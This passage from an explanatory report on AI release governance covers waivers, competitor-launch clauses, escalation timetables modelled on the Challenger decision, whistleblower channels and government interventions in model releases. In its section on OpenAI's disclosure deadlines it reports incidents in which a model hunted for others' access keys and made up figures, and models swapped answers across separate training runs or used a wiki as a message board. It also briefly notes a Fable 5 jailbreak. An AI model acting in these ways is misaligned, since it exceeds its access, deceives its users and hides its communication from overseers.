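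AI partners could use the same approach. Two product managers might waive a test of translation quality, while a waiver involving medical advice would need approval from the heads of safety at both companies. To guard against the same problem, someone who does not work on the launch should assign the grade, and the higher grade should apply if the partners disagree. The partners could also need the agreement of a doctor, appointed to speak for the 400,000 users in the search trial, before waiving a medical test. The doctor couldn't know what each user would accept, but she would have no sales target.

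### When a competitor has already launched

A rival's launch is probably the most tempting reason for a waiver, and some companies have provided for it in advance. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a system with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the company assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's release could change the result for Meta's own model.

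There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If one company's chatbot gives anybody instructions for an attack, a second company's refusal to provide them achieves less. Keeping a better-protected product off the market might even send customers to the dangerous one.

But a second release can still add risk. The rival's chatbot may have few users, or work badly in the local language, while the search assistant reaches 40 million people. The rival might also withdraw its model a week later, leaving the operator's as the only dangerous one available.

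These clauses also let the least careful company lower everyone's standards. Suppose five companies each block 99% of dangerous requests, and a sixth enters the market blocking 80%. If the clause requires them only to be more protective than the rival, the first five could all drop to 81%. The other conditions might stop them, but each company decides for itself whether it has met those. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors and warned that this could weaken standards collectively over time.

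The operator judges whether the rival's system is comparable, and gets to launch if it decides that it is. This can lead to unjustified waivers even if the operator is honest. Suppose rivals release 100 systems, of which 20 are truly comparable. A neutral judge who is right 90% of the time would allow 18 justified waivers and 8 unjustified ones. An operator that decides doubtful cases in its own favour might recognise all 20 comparable systems but also wrongly count 40% of the other 80 as comparable. It would then grant itself 32 unjustified waivers.

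Partners can reduce this problem by testing the rival's model, which is usually possible once it is public. Both companies could put the same questions to the rival's model and their own, and the neutral chair could decide whether the results are comparable. If the rival has only announced its model, the partners cannot make this comparison, and the waiver should wait until they can.

### Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause

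Anthropic's earlier safety policies committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. But the 2025 versions let it lower its requirements if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge, and its new policy would not require a pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone. The company also promised regular reports on the risks of its models. One critic, Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never trigger an alarm.

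Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a pause by one company might do little except move its customers elsewhere. A company that no longer intends to keep a promise should also say so. But the new condition could easily leave no company required to pause. If three companies are roughly level, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even if all three would prefer that everyone did. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is ahead, and a company is least likely to feel safely ahead when competition is fierce, which is when a pledge to pause matters most.

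If a contract requires a developer to follow its "current safety policy", the distributor loses some protection whenever the developer weakens that policy. The contract should instead name a dated version or copy the important requirements. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell such changes from sensible revisions without a change log.

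### What to write down

A waiver record should let someone who was not involved understand the decision a year later. In the running example, suppose the agreement requires every new model to pass an eight-day test with 600 photographs of medicines and injuries, because users may ask about them. The distributor has switched off photo uploads for the trial, so it asks the developer to waive the test.

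| Part of the record | Entry for the search trial |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Photograph test: no more than three dangerous answers in 600 |
| Exact version | Model 6.2, build 118, with digital fingerprints of its weights and filters |
| Where the waiver applies | 400,000 users in one country, 9 to 23 March |
| Reason | Users can't upload photographs during the trial |
| Evidence | 200 attempted uploads on 4 March, all blocked |
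| Dissent | A developer's engineer objected that the model can still open pictures on web pages; it did so in 4 of her 50 attempts |
| Substitute safeguards | The distributor blocked web pictures on 5 March; the engineer made 300 more attempts and none succeeded |
| Approvers | Heads of safety at both companies, 6 March, 14:10 and 15:35 |
| Expiry | 23 March at 18:00, or as soon as anyone changes the model or allows pictures |
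| Who was told | The chair, both safety teams, the launch team and the night-shift engineers |

The distributor had tested the uploads but overlooked the web pages, and without the engineer's objection the partners would have waived the test on a false assumption. The record should keep her objection even though the distributor dealt with it, because the next person to waive this test may forget about web pages too.

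The number of attempts also matters. If she had made only 50 more and none had succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 6%. With 300 attempts and no successes, the upper limit is about 1%. If the record described the block only as "tested", a reader couldn't tell which limit applied.

Because the record names the exact version, the distributor cannot use the waiver for build 119, which might handle pictures differently. The expiry works best if the launch software enforces it. If somebody has to remember to end the waiver at six o'clock, the exception may become permanent without anyone noticing.

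Lawyers may object that a written dissent could be used against the company in court. The risk is real, and it gives managers a reason to settle awkward questions by phone. The partners can counter that incentive by agreeing that a waiver without a complete record has no effect, so managers need the record to launch. In a real emergency, managers could first record the requirement, version, reason, approvers and expiry, and complete the rest within 24 hours.

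### A shared register of approvals

The partners should keep approvals, refusals, waivers and scope rulings in one register that both companies, their directors and the chair can read, because even a complete record is of little use if only the operator can find it. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP* (2023), a supplement to its safety rules, requires one of its centres to keep a similar database so that other offices can see which high and serious risks senior officials have accepted.

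A register makes a false claim of approval much easier to catch. Helen Toner had to ask for documents to check Altman's claim that the GPT-4 features had been approved, but with a register any director could have looked up the approvals during the meeting. This works only if everyone understands that an approval missing from the register doesn't count. Otherwise, an executive can explain the gap by claiming the paperwork is late.

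The same rule would expose a false claim that the lawyers had ruled a model outside the scope of review, because a real ruling should have an entry with a lawyer's name on it. Approvers should make their own entries, and the register should notify everyone named in it. A lawyer who is notified of a ruling she never made can then object before the launch.

The operator might also try to alter an old entry. Saparning proposes storing the evidence for each decision in a file that people can add to but not delete from. A register can do this by giving every entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its own text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If the operator changed a March entry in June, every later fingerprint would change, and the partner would notice because it keeps its own copy of the latest one. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has edited the entry, but not that the entry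 was true when written.

A bypass leaves no entry in the register, so the developer should also compare it with the daily record of models that the distributor must send under paragraph 13.

The partners could add these paragraphs to their agreement:

15. The parties keep a shared register of all approvals, refusals, waivers and scope rulings. A decision has no effect until the person who made it has entered it.
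16. A waiver must contain every part of the agreed record. In an emergency, the approvers may complete the evidence, dissent, safeguards and list of people told within 24 hours.
17. A competitor's launch is not a ground for a waiver unless the chair has compared both models on the agreed tests and found them equally dangerous.
18. If the parties waive the same requirement three times in a year, they must amend it or explain in the register why they have kept it.

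Paragraph 15 could delay an urgent decision if the register stops working. A decision to stop or to return to the old model should therefore take effect immediately and be recorded in the register afterwards.

### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. If a developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death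 or serious injury.

The statute also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. A developer that waived a test in its framework and then publicly claimed to have completed every one could be violating the statute. Stelling and colleagues note that fines can reach $1 million per violation but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A false claim about a partner's approval might not count if only a private contract required that approval.

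New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a waiver record. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The company must explain in the report why it considers the risks acceptable, what could make that judgement wrong, and how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders contributed. It must also log how and why it changes its safety framework, and keep documentation for at least ten years after releasing a model. It must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

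None of these rules specifically requires a company to record that it waived a partner's test or overruled a partner's objection. They also fall mainly on the developer, although the distributor may be the first to learn that something has gone wrong. If the distributor finds dangerous medical answers but doesn't mention them for two weeks, the developer may not have begun preparing a report by then. The contract should require the distributor to report such incidents to the developer within 24 hours, with the model version and any waiver that applied to it.

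## Escalation when the parties disagree

The agreement for the search trial lets either company stop a release and names a chair to settle certain disputes. But the chair has no deadline, and an engineer who notices a problem has no sure way to reach anyone who can act on it. Partners therefore need an escalation procedure that passes a disagreement or breach to a named higher decision-maker within a set time.

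### The parts of a procedure

An engineer at the developer might find, on the fourth day of the trial, that the search assistant recommends too much painkiller for small children when parents ask in the local language. The distributor's medical lead might read the same answers and think the engineer has mistranslated them.

The procedure should start even if one side considers the matter trivial. A written safety objection from anyone working on the release is a good trigger. If the objection has to be "significant", a manager who wants to avoid a dispute can decide that it isn't.

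Notice should go to the chair and to a named person at each company, with a deputy for nights and weekends. If it went only to the engineer's manager, the distributor wouldn't learn about the doses unless that manager passed the objection on.

Each escalation step needs a time limit, and someone has to make the final decision. The partners' two chief executives are a poor choice because they also negotiate prices and licences with each other, and one of them might drop a sound objection in return for a larger share of the revenue.

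The directors of both companies should hear about any dispute that their safety staff can't settle. Regulators' deadlines keep running while the partners argue. For example, partners who spent ten working days debating whether the wrong doses counted as an incident would miss New York's 72-hour deadline. They should therefore report first and correct the report later.

### What happens while people argue

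The most important part of the procedure is the default, which is what happens to the release until somebody decides. The search trial lasts 14 days. If it continues while the companies take ten days to settle the dispute, 71% of it will be over before they finish. The distributor will have most of what it wanted even if the chair rules against it, so it has no reason to hurry.

If the trial pauses instead, the distributor wants a quick decision and the developer has little reason to hurry. One side gains from delay under either default, so the partners should compare what delay costs under each. If each day of pausing costs the distributor $100,000, and each day of running a dangerous trial does $3 million of harm, pausing is cheaper on average when the objection has more than a 1 in 30 chance of being right.

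Most objections could therefore be wrong and pausing would still be the better default, at least where an older model can take over.

### The constraint on Challenger's boosters

NASA had a formal escalation system when it launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings in each joint were supposed to keep the gas in.

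The Presidential Commission on the accident, led by William Rogers, found that warnings about the O-rings had not reached the officials who approved the launch. NASA divided its shuttle managers into levels. Level III managers each ran one part of the shuttle, such as the boosters. Level II ran the whole programme, and Level I was at headquarters.

In mid-1985, engineers examining a used booster found that one O-ring had never sealed and that gas had damaged the second. Lawrence Mulloy, the Level III manager in charge of the boosters, placed a launch constraint on later flights. Under the written definition, NASA had to fix the problem before each launch or show beforehand that it would not occur on that flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint himself for each flight.

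NASA's rules required managers to report launch constraints to Level II. According to the Presidential Commission, managers at Levels I and II did not know about this constraint or the six consecutive waivers before Challenger's last flight.

The constraint then disappeared from the records. In December 1985, staff at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, asked their contractor, Morton Thiokol, to close problems that had long been open. Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problem, although it had not yet fixed it. When Rogers asked why, Thiokol engineer Brian Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, somebody at Marshall recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that this was a mistake. As a result, the reviewers of Challenger's flight saw neither an open constraint nor a waiver to question.

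Following the rule might not have saved Challenger. The launch constraint applied to the joint at the rocket's nozzle, while the joint that failed connected two segments of the booster. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that the damage had proved NASA's analysis of the nozzle joint wrong, which should have cast doubt on its similar analysis of the other joints. In August 1985, headquarters had also received a detailed briefing on O-ring damage, which concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Senior officials therefore knew about the problem, but they did not know that a manager had formally made it a reason not to launch and then waived that constraint six times.

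Warnings also disappeared when reports were summarized for senior managers. After the coldest flight to date, at 53°F in January 1985, engineers warned in an 18-page briefing that low temperatures made leaks more likely. The version that reached Level I was one page long and did not mention temperature. If AI partners escalate a dispute, the senior decision-makers should receive the engineer's own words along with any summary.

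### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would fall far below that of any previous launch. In a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol told Marshall that NASA should delay the launch. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, advised his boss, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager. Reinartz did not, and he later confirmed to the commission that this was his decision.

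The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Mulloy disputed the reasoning, and George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by it. But Hardy also said he would not recommend launching against the contractor's advice.

NASA's default was reasonable in principle, because a refusal by Thiokol would probably have stopped the launch. The discussion then turned to whether Thiokol would keep refusing. Its managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, continued to object. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching.

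Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Boisjoly was asked to quantify his concern but couldn't because he lacked the data. Since the burden of proof had changed, the lack of data counted in favor of launching.

The engineers had a stronger case than they realised. The managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage, and saw no pattern. The commission later added the undamaged flights and found damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. An escalation file should include the cases where nothing went wrong, since they can show what the failures have in common.

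When Thiokol announced its new position, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Boisjoly later testified that nobody had asked for his view of the final decision. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call, and was told that his concerns would be passed on as advice. Around 11:30 p.m. Mulloy phoned Aldrich about bad weather for the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the O-rings.

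Mulloy said he had considered it a Level III matter that Level III had resolved. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, compared it to a two-hour argument with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, and said he thought he would tell the pilot, or at least mention it.

The launch director, the head of Level I and Aldrich all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said that he would not have launched if he had known. This is easier to say after a disaster, but it is plausible because he only needed to postpone the flight, as NASA had already done the day before because of wind.

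The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". Many AI developers would face similar pressure if their distributor supplied most of their revenue. A right to refuse is much less useful to a company that can't risk annoying its partner, so the agreement should ensure that an engineer's objection reaches the chair even if her managers withdraw it.

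### Normalization of deviance

In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described the "normalization of deviance", a process in which people gradually come to accept departures from their own standards as normal. She had begun studying the Challenger disaster because it looked like a clear case of misconduct, but she changed her mind after reading NASA's documents.

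Each time O-rings came back damaged, engineers studied the damage, adjusted something and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The shuttle's repeated returns seemed to prove them right. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, called this reasoning "a kind of Russian roulette". Vaughan argued that a warning could look weak because its circumstances seemed unlikely to recur, or routine because it had occurred so often. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* quotes her conclusion that mistakes of this kind are "socially organized and systematically produced".

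The main criticism of Vaughan's account is that it excuses managers who knew enough to act differently. According to Psych Safety's summary of her book, she found that no rules were broken, and she told Times Higher Education (*Risk in the rules*) that she had to call the violations "alleged". Yet the Presidential Commission identified a written requirement to take launch constraints to Level II, which nobody followed. Reinartz had also heard a colleague recommend telling Aldrich, so he had at least considered the alternative.

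Vaughan is more persuasive about what the managers believed than about whether they followed the rules. Mulloy could sincerely have thought the joint was safe and still have had a duty to report the constraint. Vaughan's account also implies that partners can't rely on the threat of punishment, because it won't make people escalate a risk they sincerely believe is normal. An automatic notice to the other company works whether the manager is complacent or dishonest.

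### Channels for staff at AI companies

Employees may also need a way to raise concerns without going through their managers. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on the right to warn about advanced AI. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

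Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had refused to sign OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which barred departing staff from criticising the company. He risked losing shares worth about $1.7 million, according to a *New York Times* report carried by the NZ Herald. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, would drop the clause, and already had an anonymous hotline.

Kokotajlo's complaint about the joint safety board with Microsoft shows the limits of a hotline. He said he was told that the board had learned of the test in India but did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw disputed this and said that a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved the release in early 2023. If Kokotajlo was right, the people responsible knew about the test but weren't obliged to act on what they knew.

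Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff can report a safety concern to their managers, to the compliance team or through an anonymous line. The compliance team consults experts and may send the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the directors' Safety and Security Committee. Employees have no guaranteed access to the directors, because the compliance team can conclude that the right people are already dealing with it.

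Under the policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and normally provides an update within 30 days. It sets no such limits for safety concerns, and it doesn't promise to delay a launch while it considers one. An intentional breach of its safety policies counts as misconduct, but 30 days is more than twice the length of the search trial.

Some of this caution is defensible. Safety staff often disagree in good faith, and the directors would soon stop reading complaints if every one went to them. OpenAI also prohibits retaliation and tells staff that they can go to outside authorities without informing the company first. But someone who objects the night before a launch needs an answer before it goes ahead.

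### Whether a partner's staff have protection

OpenAI's policy covers its employees, its "extended workforce" and anyone else who provides services to it, including contractors who test its models. It usually doesn't cover an engineer who runs a distributor's search assistant, because she works for one of OpenAI's customers. OpenAI asks its own staff to report misconduct by suppliers and partners, so they could report a distributor's bypass of a safety check more easily than the distributor's employees could report it to OpenAI.

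The law leaves a similar gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the statute, but only if those employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't protect independent contractors, or the distributor's staff unless their company also trains frontier models. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter, so a two-week trial could end months before the directors see a report about it.

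Other whistleblower laws may help, but they usually protect only people who report illegal conduct. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who advised the people who wrote the 2024 letter, told *The New York Times* that AI employees need to be able to discuss risks that break no law. Skipping a partner's safety check may break only a private contract.

The annex to OpenAI's policy applies in EU countries where the company has at least 50 employees. It extends protection to contractors, subcontractors, suppliers and former staff where the EU's whistleblower directive requires it. But this protection, too, mainly covers reports of possible breaches of EU law.

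Partners can fill much of the gap by contract. They could let each other's staff report concerns to the chair and promise not to punish anyone who does so in good faith. Reporting to the chair is better than reporting to the other company's safety team, because the two companies may be rivals and a warning might contain trade secrets. The contract should state that employees can enforce the promise not to punish them, since a court may otherwise decide that only the companies can enforce it.

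### OpenAI's reporting deadlines

In September 2026 OpenAI adopted deadlines for telling the public when its models misbehave. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that it also disclosed six earlier cases. In one, a model searched public code for other people's access keys, failed to get the earnings figures it was looking for and made them up. In another, models used an internal software store to exchange answers between training runs that were supposed to be separate.

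Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer and generally concern complex cases involving third parties. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

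These deadlines are a large improvement on OpenAI's earlier practice. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates that include 25 May, 9 July and 9 August. OpenAI published all six cases on 16 September, 114, 69 and 38 days after those dates. The company also covers incidents even if they cause no harm and are not part of a pattern, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

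A partner should not rely on these deadlines, though. An incident involving a partner is likely to count as a complex case with a third party, which has no fixed deadline. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's own senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further, so they also influence which deadline applies. If the deadline is counted only from when they classify an incident, slow classification delays every later step. A distributor running the affected model needs to know within hours, long before the public does.

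OpenAI's deadlines are also voluntary. After OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover events like this. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the incident didn't fit neatly into the EU code's reporting categories either, and that, according to Reuters, OpenAI's leadership had known about it weeks earlier.

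In August, OpenAI proposed that California's SB 53 also require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Fortune, 2026). Partners who agree to report incidents need this kind of monitoring too, because they can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

### When someone says that legal has cleared it

Someone may try to end a dispute by saying that a lawyer or safety reviewer has already approved the release. Whoever hears this should ask the lawyer or reviewer directly, as Mira Murati did when she checked with Jason Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo.

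Information gets lost as messages are passed along, even when nobody lies. If each person in a chain has an 80% chance of passing on an important reservation, there is a 41% chance that it will get through four people. Reservations are often lost first, because "legal has cleared it" is easier to remember than "legal has cleared it for adults, if the filter is on".

Written proof doesn't fully solve the problem. At 5 a.m. on the day of Challenger's launch, Mulloy and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that discussions had resolved it. Lucas saw Thiokol's signed recommendation to launch, which was genuine, but he didn't know that its engineers still objected. He would have learned this by calling Boisjoly, one of those engineers. Lucas testified that he would have objected himself if he had known that almost all of them opposed the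 launch.

When partners call the person said to have approved a launch, they should ask what that person decided, for which version of the model, on what conditions, and who disagreed, because a question like "Did you clear this?" invites a yes. Some executives may take the call as an insult, so the partners should require it before every disputed launch, whoever claims there was approval. The call takes about five minutes. If the person named can't be reached, the others should proceed as if there were no approval.

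### A timetable for the search trial

The clock starts when someone enters an objection in the shared register.

| Time limit | Who acts | What they must do | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Anyone working on the release | Enter the objection, which notifies both heads of safety and the chair | There is no open objection, so the trial continues |
| 2 hours | The head of safety on the objector's side, or a deputy | Stop the trial, or record why it can continue | The trial stops automatically |
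| 24 hours | The party that stopped the trial | Give written reasons | The other party can ask the chair to end the stop |
| 48 hours | Both heads of safety | Speak to the objector and try to agree on a solution | The dispute goes to the chief executives |
| 72 hours | Both chief executives | Agree in writing | The dispute goes to the chair, and both boards receive the full file |
| 5 working days after receiving the dispute and the logs | The chair | Decide | A deputy chair has 5 more working days, and the trial stays stopped |

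The partners could add these paragraphs to their agreement:

19. Anyone working on a release for either party, including a contractor, may enter an objection. The parties must then follow the timetable. While an objection is open, nobody may launch the model or add users.
20. Managers may not close an objection for the person who raised it. If that person still disagrees, the chair must read the objection and speak to that person before the release goes ahead.
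21. A stop does not lapse under paragraph 3 while the dispute is in the timetable. If the chair finds that it rests on new evidence of a risk named in paragraph 2, it lasts until both parties approve the release again. In other cases, the chair may end it.
22. The party that stops a release must describe what it observed and why that worries it, but need not prove that the model is dangerous. If it gives no such reasons, the chair must end the stop within one working day of a request.
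23. Staff and contractors of either party may contact the chair in confidence, whatever their confidentiality agreements say. Neither party may punish them for a report made in good faith, and they may enforce this paragraph themselves.
24. Each party must tell the other about a safety incident within 24 hours of discovering it. Neither may delay a report to a regulator because of a dispute.

In the children's painkiller case, the developer's engineer enters her objection at 9 a.m. on a Monday, and her head of safety stops the trial by 11. The two heads of safety can't agree on the translation, and neither can the chief executives. The chair receives the dispute and the logs on Thursday morning, asks two independent pharmacists who speak the language to read the answers, and has to decide by the following Thursday.

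If the pharmacists find the doses correct, the trial can resume, and the distributor has lost ten days. If they find errors, the chair might let the trial continue with a filter that blocks questions about children's medicine, provided both companies have tested it. If the chair falls ill, the deputy has until the Thursday after that to decide. The pause is long for a two-week trial, but users still have the old assistant.

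Paragraph 21 sets a different rule for deadlocks over a more serious risk. If the developer finds new evidence that the model helps people plan cyberattacks, the trial stays stopped until both companies approve it again. Without this rule, the stop could expire after ten working days, even though the developer could have refused to approve the same model for the same reason before the launch. The distributor can improve the model or ask the chair to rule that the evidence doesn't concern a cyberattack, but it can't restart the trial just by waiting.

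A bad-faith objection is harder to deal with. For example, a developer that plans to launch a rival product on Wednesday might stop the distributor's trial at 9 a.m. on Monday, citing "security concerns". If the developer has given no observation to support this by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the distributor can ask the chair to end the stop, which the chair must do by Wednesday morning. The developer would have gained two days and cost the distributor about $200,000, but paragraph 3 would prevent it from stopping the trial again without new evidence.

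A more careful developer could invent a plausible test result, and the stop could last ten days or more while the chair repeated the test. The distributor might sue if the result proved false. But a large automatic penalty for every failed objection would also deter someone like Boisjoly, who was right but couldn't prove it. The penalty should apply only when the chair finds that the company knew its objection was false, and never to an engineer who reported honestly.

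## Governments and outside evaluators as parties to the check

The two companies in the search trial have only the powers their contract gives them. A government can stop a release under laws that neither company agreed to, even if it raised no objection earlier. An outside evaluator may find a serious fault but have no power to stop the release.

### The order of 2 June 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful AI models before release. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before offering it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together.

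The framework applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The reviewer therefore decides which models are covered, using a test that the developer may never see in full. A developer that objects can stay out, at least on paper, because the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance.

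The order's general provisions also leave the agencies' existing legal powers intact and create no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer could hand over its model for 30 days, hear no objection, and still have no claim under the order if an agency blocked the model the next day.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist*. The agencies had until 1 August to write the details, but the government intervened in two releases before the end of June.

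### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 12 June, shortly after launching Fable 5, Anthropic switched off that model and a related one, Mythos 5, for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls, the laws that restrict sending sensitive technology abroad.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company disabled the models for all customers to make sure it complied. It obeyed the legal order but disputed the reasons for it.

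The government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that the government raised no objection when Anthropic announced the planned release. Nobody has described a signed approval, so Anthropic had only the government's cooperation and its lack of objection to rely on, and neither bound the government afterwards.

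Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, and gave users nothing they couldn't get from other public models.

A government has good reason to keep the power to stop a model after launch, because people keep finding weaknesses that the testers missed. Officials may also have had classified evidence they couldn't share. But if the concern was the one Anthropic described, export controls were a poor fit, because they restrict who may use a model, and a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal.

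Anthropic also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but it had already warned at launch that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak. If that warning is right, the government needs a standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall, and it had not published one.

Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It says it received only verbal evidence. A private partner that stopped the search trial would have 24 hours to describe what it had observed.

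The two sides were still discussing Fable's return in late June, The Decoder reported, and the model later came back. In the meantime, the dispute also hurt Fable's customers, who had no say in it. One legal-technology startup sued the government, claiming that losing Fable had done it "immediate and existential harm", according to IBTimes UK.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. It advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need a way to establish their users' nationality. A distributor that could establish nationality might have kept a restricted model running for some of its customers.

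### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

As OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6, the government asked it to start with a small group of partners. The Decoder reported that Altman told employees officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during this preview. He hoped for a broader release a couple of weeks later.

OpenAI had expected a staggered launch but not individual approval of customers or a limit of about 20 partners, according to IBTimes UK. On 26 June it announced the model and said publicly that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default".

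No report identifies a law that required OpenAI to accept these terms. The request came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office. After OpenAI had shared its plan with senior officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Altman and warned him not to proceed without approval from more agencies. Lutnick's department had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable earlier that month, so OpenAI could see the risk of refusing whether or not he mentioned it.

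| What the government did | Legal force | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Offered early review under the June order | Voluntary | Decline to take part |
| Barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 | Binding directive | Comply, and challenge it afterwards |
| Approved GPT-5.6's first customers | A request, backed by pressure | Refuse, and risk a directive |

Lutnick's call also shows that one official's agreement may not settle the matter with the next. A company dealing with a government should ask which office can give a final answer, and get that answer in writing. Even then, the answer may not bind an agency with its own legal powers.

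IBTimes UK offers a fairer reading of the episode, that officials were improvising with an unfinished framework. Customer-by-customer approval also allows a limited release, which is better than a ban if the government really fears misuse. But it lets officials choose which businesses get a new product first. The government had also been discussing a stake in OpenAI for more than a year, according to a CNBC report that IBTimes UK cites. If it bought one, it would profit from the success of a company whose models it reviews, and OpenAI's rivals would have reason to distrust its decisions.

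### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also be the party that wants a restriction removed. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, under a contract worth up to $200 million when it decided that its AI suppliers should permit every lawful use. Anthropic accepted most military work but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

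On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop them, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's powers to do this exist mainly to keep out suppliers that an enemy could use for spying or sabotage. Besides ending Anthropic's own contract, the designation threatened its sales to other companies that work for the Pentagon.

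Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked Trump's instruction and the designation made under one of the statutes. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She reasoned that if the Pentagon feared Anthropic might interfere with its operations, it could simply stop using Claude.

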